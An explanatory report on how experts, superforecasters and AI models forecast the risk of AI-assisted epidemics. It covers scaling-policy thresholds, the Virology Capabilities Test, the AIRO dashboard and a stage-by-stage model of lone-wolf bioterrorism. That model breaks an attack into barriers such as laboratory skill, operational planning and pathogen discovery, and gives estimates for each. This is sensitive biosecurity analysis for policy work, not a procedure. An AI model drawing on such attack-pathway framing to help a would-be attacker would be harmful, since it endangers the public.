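# Forecasting AI-enabled biological risk to guide frontier AI scaling decisions and safeguards

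## What scaling policies are and why they need forecasts

A scaling policy is an AI developer's published rules for what safeguards, or limits on training and release, it will apply if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. Scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The dangers these policies most often cover include cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons.

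No epidemic has yet come from an AI-assisted attack, so developers and governments can't estimate the risk from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. Scaling policies rely mostly on tests of what models can do, but developers and governments can also ask well-informed people to forecast, in numbers, what would follow from those abilities.

### How AI could help someone cause a biological disaster

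Few people have the skill to cause an epidemic on purpose, few want to, and the two groups hardly overlap. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people.

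A general-purpose AI model, one that handles many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT or Claude, could provide skill to people who have the motive to cause biological harm but lack the expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how such a model gathers scattered technical information, explains it in terms a beginner can follow, and helps work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Troubleshooting matters because much laboratory skill is tacit and normally learned through hands-on practice. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the worry as anyone being able to have an expert adviser on call. Such an adviser cannot supply equipment or materials, and some experts think the difficulty of getting them would still stop most novices.

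Trained biologists do not need a tutor, but a model might speed up their work or help them create a threat that does not exist in nature. Making a novel pathogen still takes rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and AI could reduce all of these requirements. Specialist biological design tools, which researchers train on data such as protein structures, matter more for this risk than chatbots do, but the distinction is becoming less clear because AI agents can now operate these tools for users.

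Some policies, including OpenAI's, set one threshold for help to novices with known threats and another for help to experts with new ones. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the Forum's members fully agree only on the importance of measuring help for novices. Help for novices mainly changes how many people could attempt an attack, while help for experts mainly changes how bad the worst attack could be, so forecasters have to estimate different quantities for each. Evidence about one kind of help is weak evidence about the other, and specialists still disagree about which group gains more from AI.

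Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other tools such as internet search. An uplift study compares a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that attempts it without. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Researchers can't legally or safely test the real task, so they substitute harmless ones that require similar skills.

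If evaluators always compare a new model with the tools already available, including last year's AI, each release could show little uplift even as the total help available keeps growing. Some developers have avoided this by comparing new models with the tools of a fixed past year, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this baseline may become too rigid as the world changes.

### The if-then rule

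The Carnegie Endowment words the general form of a scaling policy this way: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development as needed until they are.

The "if" starts from a threat scenario. In the Carnegie example, the attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A model reaches the capability threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The threshold is therefore defined by a probability that no ordinary test measures.

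Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone build and release a biological weapon, because that would mean asking volunteers to do it. They use approximations instead. The expensive ones give people laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, and the cheap and common ones are exams. Because an exam is deliberately easier than the real task, a model that does badly in a biology exam would probably be of little help to an attacker, but one that does well may or may not be useful.

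Developers compare the results with the threshold, often leaving a buffer so that they act before a model reaches it. They then apply safeguards, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can remove the refusals. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

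Commitments to halt deployment or development are the least reliable part of scaling policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Two months after that count, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company reasoned that a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors.

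The one-way inference from exams has also started to affect decisions about safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that OpenAI gave a similar reason for the safeguards on its ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also commits the company not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". How small the risks must be, and whether they have shrunk that far, are questions about the probability of harm, and a policy written in terms of capabilities gives no way to answer them.

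### One test and what it leaves open

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example of a capability evaluation because much of the forecasting work refers to it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the test's makers, describes 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, developed with 57 virologists. The questions cover the kinds of practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. They are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material.

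Virologists also set the human baseline for the VCT, each answering questions from their own subfield that they had neither written nor reviewed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only remainder. "Expert level" on the text-only questions therefore means matching specialists who got most of the answers wrong. Forecasters have also used a higher threshold, the score of the best of five teams of virologists.

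In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on the VCT. AI Frontiers argues that such publicly available models raise the risk of an epidemic by orders of magnitude, because a few hundred people from top virology programmes once had these skills and hundreds of millions of people can now consult a chatbot. This argument multiplies the number of skilled people and holds everything else fixed. It assumes that a model's exam score turns into competence in a beginner's hands, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Estimating the risk also requires a figure for how many of those users would want to cause an epidemic. The record of trained biologists suggests that the fraction is tiny, but among hundreds of millions of users it could still amount to many people.

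Two careful readers could accept the same VCT score, yet one could estimate a yearly risk many times higher than the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) rejects the idea of calculating risk directly from a model's capabilities as infeasible, because the links between them are too complex. Its alternative, used in industries such as nuclear power, is to ask specialists for structured estimates of quantities that analysts cannot measure. Who should supply these estimates remains open. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered domain experts, practised forecasters and AI models that simulate experts, but found no settled way to check any of them against reality.

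### Three questions for a forecast

We cannot determine from the VCT score alone how likely serious harm is if models have a certain ability. An estimate has to combine that ability with everything else an attack would require, including motive, materials and luck.

Developers also need to predict when models will cross the next threshold, because safeguards take time to build and testing today's model does not by itself show when that will happen. AI Frontiers says it can take months to decide which questions a model should refuse, write training examples, and build filters, test them and install them across every product. Protecting against theft can require hiring whole teams. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that developers predict how many years away a capability is and plan their staffing backwards from that date. If the capability arrives early, the developer must either delay the model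 or release it with weaker protection than the policy intended.

Decision-makers also need to estimate how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk. A developer can measure how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but that figure doesn't account for attackers who switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the filter. Some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, act outside AI. To compare them with a filter, decision-makers need to express both effects in the same unit, most naturally the change in the probability of harm.

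### Probability forecasts and how they are scored

A probability forecast assigns a probability to a clearly defined event within a stated period. For example, a traveller has a morning flight in a season when it snows one morning in five. The traveller puts the chance of missing the flight at 30% if it snows and 5% if it does not. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The 30% is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event if a stated condition holds. The 10% corresponds to what forecasters of biological harm call the baseline risk, the probability before they add assumptions about AI capabilities or safeguards. It already reflects the traveller's opinion about the weather, just as the baseline risk of an epidemic reflects whatever AI progress the forecaster expects. The baseline therefore does not describe a world without AI. If leaving an hour earlier would cut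 the 30% to 12%, that reduction is the forecast benefit of a safeguard.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applied this scheme to epidemics. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, meaning one started by a deliberate or accidental release, that causes more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year as a baseline and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the VCT (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

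A person who believed both the 0.3% baseline and the 1.5% conditional figure could give the capability at most a one-in-five chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%. Once a model passes the test, the conditional figure becomes the better guide to what that person believes. The two figures are medians across many people, so they need not be exactly consistent.

The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% may also reflect faster AI progress in general, not only the harm that this capability would do. If AI matches top virologists early, it has probably advanced faster than expected in other ways too, and a forecaster who imagines that world may raise their risk estimate for both reasons.

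The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instructed AI forecasters to minimise it. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. The traveller who gave a 10% chance of missing the flight scores 0.01 after catching it and 0.81 after missing it. For very rare events, the score barely distinguishes between forecasters. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Questions about less rare events that resolve sooner, such as the date on which a model passes the VCT, give a much quicker check on a forecaster's judgement.

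## How forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics are obtained

Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics come from either surveying people or asking AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has done both. It published a survey of experts and superforecasters in July 2025, and in September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which AI models revise their forecasts every week.

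### Surveying experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its 46 experts from the faculty of highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, a professional body called the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. The institute reports that 59% of them had expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory research, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory research only. Forecasters need both kinds of expertise because the forecast depends on how hard the laboratory work is and how many people would attempt it.

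People recruited through workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist does. The 22 superforecasters are a partial check on this bias, since the institute invited them for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and not for any interest in biology.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked each participant to estimate the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then to estimate it again under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. The scenarios included a model matching the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT, and a model doing well on long written questions about biological threats. Participants assumed that AI had achieved the stated result in the first quarter of 2026. That leaves at least 21 months before 2028 for an attacker to use the ability and for developers and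 governments to respond to it.

Even the baseline includes risk from sources other than AI, because it counts accidents, including a leak from a laboratory that never used AI.

The institute combined the answers by taking each group's median, the value with half the answers above it and half below. A single extreme answer could have shifted a mean a lot. If one expert out of 46 had answered 10%, that answer would have added about 0.2 percentage points to the mean, two-thirds of the median baseline. But the median ignores the size of extreme answers, so it does not reflect how high the few most worried experts' estimates are, even if those experts are right.

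### What they answered

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. If the yearly risk stays constant, these forecasts imply a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade. Assuming other AI capabilities raised the median by similar amounts in several cases. For example, the median was 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular living virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

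The superforecasters gave similar results, although superforecasters in a large forecasting tournament three years earlier had mostly put the risk of biological catastrophe lower than specialists did. The one exception, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, was catastrophe from natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1% against 0.85%. The groups had therefore disagreed mainly about what people would do, deliberately or by accident, and in 2025 they gave similar answers on this kind of question. With only 22 superforecasters, though, the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

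Two groups can have similar medians even when the forecasters within each group disagree enormously. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the same institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less, and a quarter answered 1% or more.

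Those two answers differ by a factor of 200, while the most-quoted capability in the 2025 study changed the median forecast by a factor of five. To estimate the level of risk, it is therefore more useful to know which forecasters to believe than what the latest model can do. The relative change in a forecast may be more reliable than its level, since forecasters who disagree about the initial risk can still agree that a capability would multiply it several times.

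Parry and colleagues surveyed most of the same people again three months later, after showing them the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. The range of answers narrowed a lot. Some of the narrowing presumably came from learning from the trial, and some may have come from people shifting their answers towards everyone else's, which makes a group look more certain without making it more accurate.

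The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval describes how much the median might have changed if the institute had surveyed a different set of similar experts, but it does not measure how far experts as a group might be from the truth.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Anyone who gives a baseline and a conditional forecast has also committed themselves, perhaps without noticing, to a view about what happens if the condition fails. The rule that connects the numbers is the one behind the example of the missed flight:

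overall risk = P × (risk with the capability) + (1 − P) × (risk without it)

P is the probability that AI has the capability by the stated date. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI has the capability, and sets P at 10%, then cases with the capability contribute 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.15% to the total. The other 0.15% comes from the 90% of cases in which AI lacks the capability, so the risk in those cases is 0.15% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17%. Other values of P give the following.

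| Chance of the capability (P) | Implied risk without it | Risk with it, as a multiple of the risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | no limit |
| 25% | below zero | impossible |

At the one-in-five ceiling, the forecaster would have to believe that no such epidemic could happen without the capability. Even 15% has a strange implication, since the forecaster would have to think that the capability multiplies the risk by 17.

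The participants could easily pass this check in 2025 because most of them did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, so they should have given early 2026 a low probability. For the same reason, their 0.3% included very little of the risk they attributed to that capability.

The 0.17% figure for "without the capability" covers every scenario in which AI had not matched the virologists by early 2026, including those in which it did so in 2027. It therefore includes some risk from AI that matches the virologists.

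The published medians can break the rule even when every member of the group obeys it. Here are three imaginary forecasters, each of them perfectly consistent:

| | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.52% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

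The bottom row would be incoherent if it came from a single person, because 30% of 1.5% is 0.45%, which is more than the stated total of 0.30%. But each median comes from a different forecaster, with the 1.5% from A and the 0.30% from B. Whether the group medians are consistent therefore doesn't show whether the individual forecasters reasoned well. To find out, researchers have to check each participant's own answers before combining them.

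### Conditional forecasts and causes

Developers and governments usually want to know what would change if they caused or prevented the condition in a conditional forecast, but the forecast does not provide this information.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the difference with an example from American politics. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer may be yes, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the opposition win and might persist into 2027. But that answer doesn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

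The same thing can happen with the VCT. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI advances very fast in every respect, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, and a 90% chance that it advances more slowly, in which case the risk is 0.17%. The overall risk is 0.3%. The forecaster also believes that AI will match the top virologists only if it advances very fast, and that troubleshooting advice of this kind does not change anyone's chance of causing an epidemic. The forecaster would still be correct to say that the risk is 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, because that test result would show that AI is advancing very fast. But preventing a model from answering virology questions would not lower this forecaster's estimate of the risk.

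Participants in the survey seem to have read the conditions partly as news about AI in general. The median forecast was 1.5% if AI did very well in an exam and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. This order is surprising if the forecasts are estimates of cause and effect, because helping non-experts make a virus is much closer to the harm than doing well in an exam. Some of the difference may be noise, since the medians come from a few dozen people. But participants may also have inferred from the exam score that models had become much better at many other things.

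In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another of the institute's projects, experts' forecasts of catastrophe depended strongly on the general pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. In May and June 2026, panel members forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecast rose fivefold with the overall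 pace of AI, without any mention of virology. These percentages don't apply to the disaster in the 2025 study, which is far smaller.

Confounding can also lower the conditional forecast. If AI reaches an alarming capability, developers may tighten their safeguards and governments may require DNA screening. A forecaster who expects these responses will give a lower conditional forecast than one who assumes nothing else changes. The capability itself could therefore raise the risk by more than the gap between 0.3% and 1.5%.

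Forecasters can get closer to a causal estimate by adding conditions. A researcher could ask for the risk if AI advances fast and passes the exam, and again if AI advances just as fast but fails it. The general speed of progress would then not explain the difference between the two answers. But ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for any panel of experts to work through. An AI model could answer them all, and Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already tries something like this, although no study has measured how well it works.

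### Forecasts made by AI models

The institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, with no more than one model from each family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

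In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each of the four models works alone. It chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute repeats the process weekly and publishes the four forecasts separately, together with their unweighted median, which is the average of the middle two.

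AIRO covers global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 10% of the world's population, and smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics. Its epidemic questions differ slightly from those in the human surveys. The 2025 study counted deaths in a single epidemic, whereas AIRO counts cumulative harm and allows a threshold such as 100,000 deaths to be reached through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. The institute sets the economic equivalent of 100,000 deaths at $220 billion, while Parry and colleagues set their economic alternative at $1 trillion. An outbreak that killed few people but closed borders and businesses could therefore count on AIRO but not in either survey, so a higher forecast on AIRO would not by itself mean that the models estimate a greater risk than the experts do.

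The institute has also asked LEAP's experts about global catastrophes, in similar but not identical words, so the answers on that subject can be compared.

| Probability of a global catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
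| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was three times the experts' estimate. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves similar chances of a catastrophe with other causes, 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts. Subtracting medians is rough, for the reasons given above, but it suggests that the models' estimates are higher for AI risk specifically, not for catastrophic risk in general.

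Part of that difference may be due to timing, since the models made their forecasts three months later and AI had advanced in between. Part may also be due to which models are in the ensemble. Opus 5 forecast 1.5%, less than the human experts, and GPT-6 Astra forecast 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the two models between them must each have forecast 4.5% to 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agree and one is far lower, so replacing one or two of them could change the median by several percentage points without any new evidence about the risk.

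The published number seems to move. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a *Financial Times* column, reported AIRO's probability of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 as less than 5%, thirteen days after the models had produced the 6%. Little that happened in those thirteen days should change a sensible forecast for the next 24 years by that much. If the weekly runs vary to this extent, a small rise or fall on the dashboard is little evidence that the risk has changed.

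AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimates the risks again assuming AI turns out more or less capable than predicted. In September the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. In one conditional forecast, each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, which AI would have a one-in-four chance of exceeding. Under that assumption, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble, which would take it from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

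This is a much smaller change than the fivefold increases in the human surveys, but the condition is also much weaker. A somewhat better score in six months would be a modest surprise, whereas LEAP's rapid scenario describes far larger changes. The index also has a practical advantage. Its score will be known in March 2027, so the prediction about capabilities can be checked, even though the catastrophe forecasts cannot. The white paper that accompanied the launch adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. These are closer to what a government would want to know, but they also depend most heavily on whether a policy would cause the change in risk or only be associated with it.

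### Whether to trust the AI forecasts

The main argument for AIRO is that AI models have become good forecasters on questions whose answers we can check. ForecastBench, also run by the institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about series such as share prices or economic statistics, and market questions come from prediction platforms where people bet on or estimate real events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led by a modest margin in an earlier round. By July 2026 that lead had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above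 the superforecasters' median on market questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether it could reject the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, all too high to reject it. A test with too little data can also fail to reject the hypothesis, even when accuracy differs. Cassi's system is also specialised to break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models of the kind AIRO uses are about six months behind such systems.

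Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the human baseline used in the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges most of the facts it cites. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the institute has extrapolated from them ever since. They also worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, while the best evidence suggests that teams do better than individuals. Matching that group is an achievement, but it falls short of matching the best that people can do.

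The more damaging problem for AIRO is that forecasters on the benchmark see the market's own price on market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. No entry demonstrably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

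ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models with and without the market price. On a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50 and copying the price would score about 71, these models scored 68.1 when given the price and only 51.5 without it. AIRO's models are newer and can search the web, so they should do better than 51.5 without a price. But no deep market exists on whether an epidemic will start from a deliberate release, so the ability to improve slightly on a good price is of limited use for that question.

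The benchmark's questions also resolve within months or a few years, and their subjects have long histories. Nobody has shown that AI models remain as accurate when they forecast as far ahead as 2050 about an event that has never happened. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such probabilities, whether from humans or machines, do not come from a validated method, unlike most forecasts that policymakers encounter. One of its two writers advises LEAP and considers that panel extremely valuable, so the objection is to probabilities of human extinction through AI, not to quantitative forecasts in general. An AI-enabled epidemic with 100,000 deaths in a given year is less exotic than extinction, but it also lacks precedents.

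AI models are also weak at conditional questions, which are the ones that matter for decisions about models. When the institute tested AI models on them in about 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters here. They also found that telling a model to adopt the outlook of people who expect very fast AI progress doesn't help, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. To study the problem, they are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real history.

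AI models may also make similar errors. Averaging four forecasts with independent errors halves the typical error, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only about 8%. Taking a median instead doesn't solve the problem. A high correlation is likely on AIRO because two companies made all four models, the models were trained on much the same text, and they search the same web, where they can find LEAP's forecasts and the 2025 study. To the extent that the models rely on those sources, AIRO is not an independent check on the human experts' opinion.

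Human and AI forecasters can also make the same errors. The top forecasters of both kinds have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, and AI then solved one. Forecasts of AI-enabled harm depend partly on forecasts of AI progress, so errors about AI progress would carry over into forecasts of harm.

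Harford points out that evidence could come sooner from AIRO's forecasts of much smaller losses of life and money, which happen often enough to compare with the predictions. LEAP has a question of this kind, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, an even chance of happening by 2035. However, the panel mostly expects it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and ranks deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. A good record on such events would show that a forecaster understands how AI systems fail, which is only part of knowing whether somebody will use one to start an epidemic.

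## Converting a test result into a yearly risk

A forecaster can estimate the risk of an epidemic by splitting the path to harm into stages, estimating each stage and multiplying the estimates. This shows how they reached the final number, which they would not have to show if they estimated the risk directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the method to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and gave each one a probability.

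Righetti (2025) applied the method to AI and biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy. He took up a question that capability evaluations leave open: if a trial finds that AI enables many more science graduates to do difficult virology, how much more likely does an epidemic become?

### One scenario and three abilities

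Righetti models a single scenario, which he calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism. One to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The 10,000 figure is a tenth of the death toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. The scenario leaves out accidents, state programmes, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to change their chances.

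He identifies three barriers that such an attacker faces, and defines an AI capability threshold for each:

- **AI Lab Coach** is help with laboratory skills. A model reaches this threshold if, in a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task within three months rises by ten percentage points. The comparison group has the internet and AI models from 2023.
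- **AI Ops Coach** is help with planning and with practical obstacles outside the laboratory. Judges appointed by the US national security community would have to give plans made with AI an average of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.
- **Virus Discovery** is help with finding a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. Most of a similar panel would have to judge that an expert team using AI had probably found one.

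None of these is an exam, so a high VCT score would not show that a model had reached any of them. Righetti starts from something much closer to the harm than an exam score, which removes one uncertain step from the calculation but requires evidence that is slow and expensive to collect.

### Multiplying the stages

The model has six parameters. A is the number of people of a given type who could afford to try, L is the share with the laboratory skill to make a known virus, and O is the share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

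chance of an epidemic in a year = (A × L × O × R, added up over all types of people) × E

expected deaths in a year = chance of an epidemic × D

The first line gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which is almost equal to the chance of at least one when the number is small.

Righetti divides people into three types because skill and motive differ so much between them. The table gives the inputs from his summary. An arrow marks an input he changes when AI reaches both the Lab Coach and Ops Coach thresholds with no new safeguards. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

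| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the skill (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share not stopped (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

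At baseline, 20% of the 150,000 PhDs have the skill and 67% of those would not be stopped, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, this group would be expected to carry out 0.006 attacks a year, or one every 166 years. The three groups together give 0.0087 attacks a year. Righetti puts E at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. With the AI capabilities, the total rises to 0.0688 attacks a year and the chance to about 1.4%. His published figures are 0.15% at baseline and roughly 1.0% with the AI capabilities.

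Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", the opposite of the label used here. The summary label is almost certainly reversed, because the body of the report defines O as the share who succeed and lists success rates of 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups. If the summary label were right, and 67% of PhDs and 33% of everyone else were stopped, the figure with AI would rise to 2.4%. The baseline would still be about 0.17%, because fewer PhDs but more novices would get through.

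The body contains a second discrepancy. Righetti writes that he raised the novices' success rate from about 20% to 50%, reasoning that anyone who manages the laboratory work is probably capable in other ways, but the table that follows lists 26%. Using 26% gives products of 0.16% and 1.1%, close to what he published, while using 50% gives about 0.2% and 2%.

### Why the simulation gives a different number

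Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each input a range rather than a single value, and a computer drew a random value for each input, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times.

Multiplying best guesses does not always give the median of the product. Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 3 or 9, so each has a median of 3 and an average of about 4.3. The nine equally likely pairs have products from 1 to 81, with a median of 9 and an average of about 18.8. Multiplying the two medians gives the median product here, but multiplying the two averages gives the average product, which is about twice as high.

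Righetti's table mixes medians and averages. His 0.3 attempts per million PhDs is the geometric midpoint of its range, 0.03 to 3 (ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end). His estimate that 20% of PhDs have the skill is closer to an average, since the geometric midpoint of its range, 5% to 50%, is about 16%. Adding the three groups together creates a further difference, because summing their medians does not usually give the median of the total.

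The median is also the wrong number for some decisions, which should use the average instead. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 3% should put the chance of an epidemic next year at the average, 1.1%, although the median is 0.2%. Righetti's results are skewed in the same way. If they are roughly lognormal, like most of his inputs, the average is about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI.

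The gap between the median and the average is larger for deaths. Righetti's figures of 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI are also medians. On the same assumption, the averages would be about four times as high, roughly 8,000 and 58,000, mostly because of a small chance that both the risk and the death toll are near the top of their ranges.

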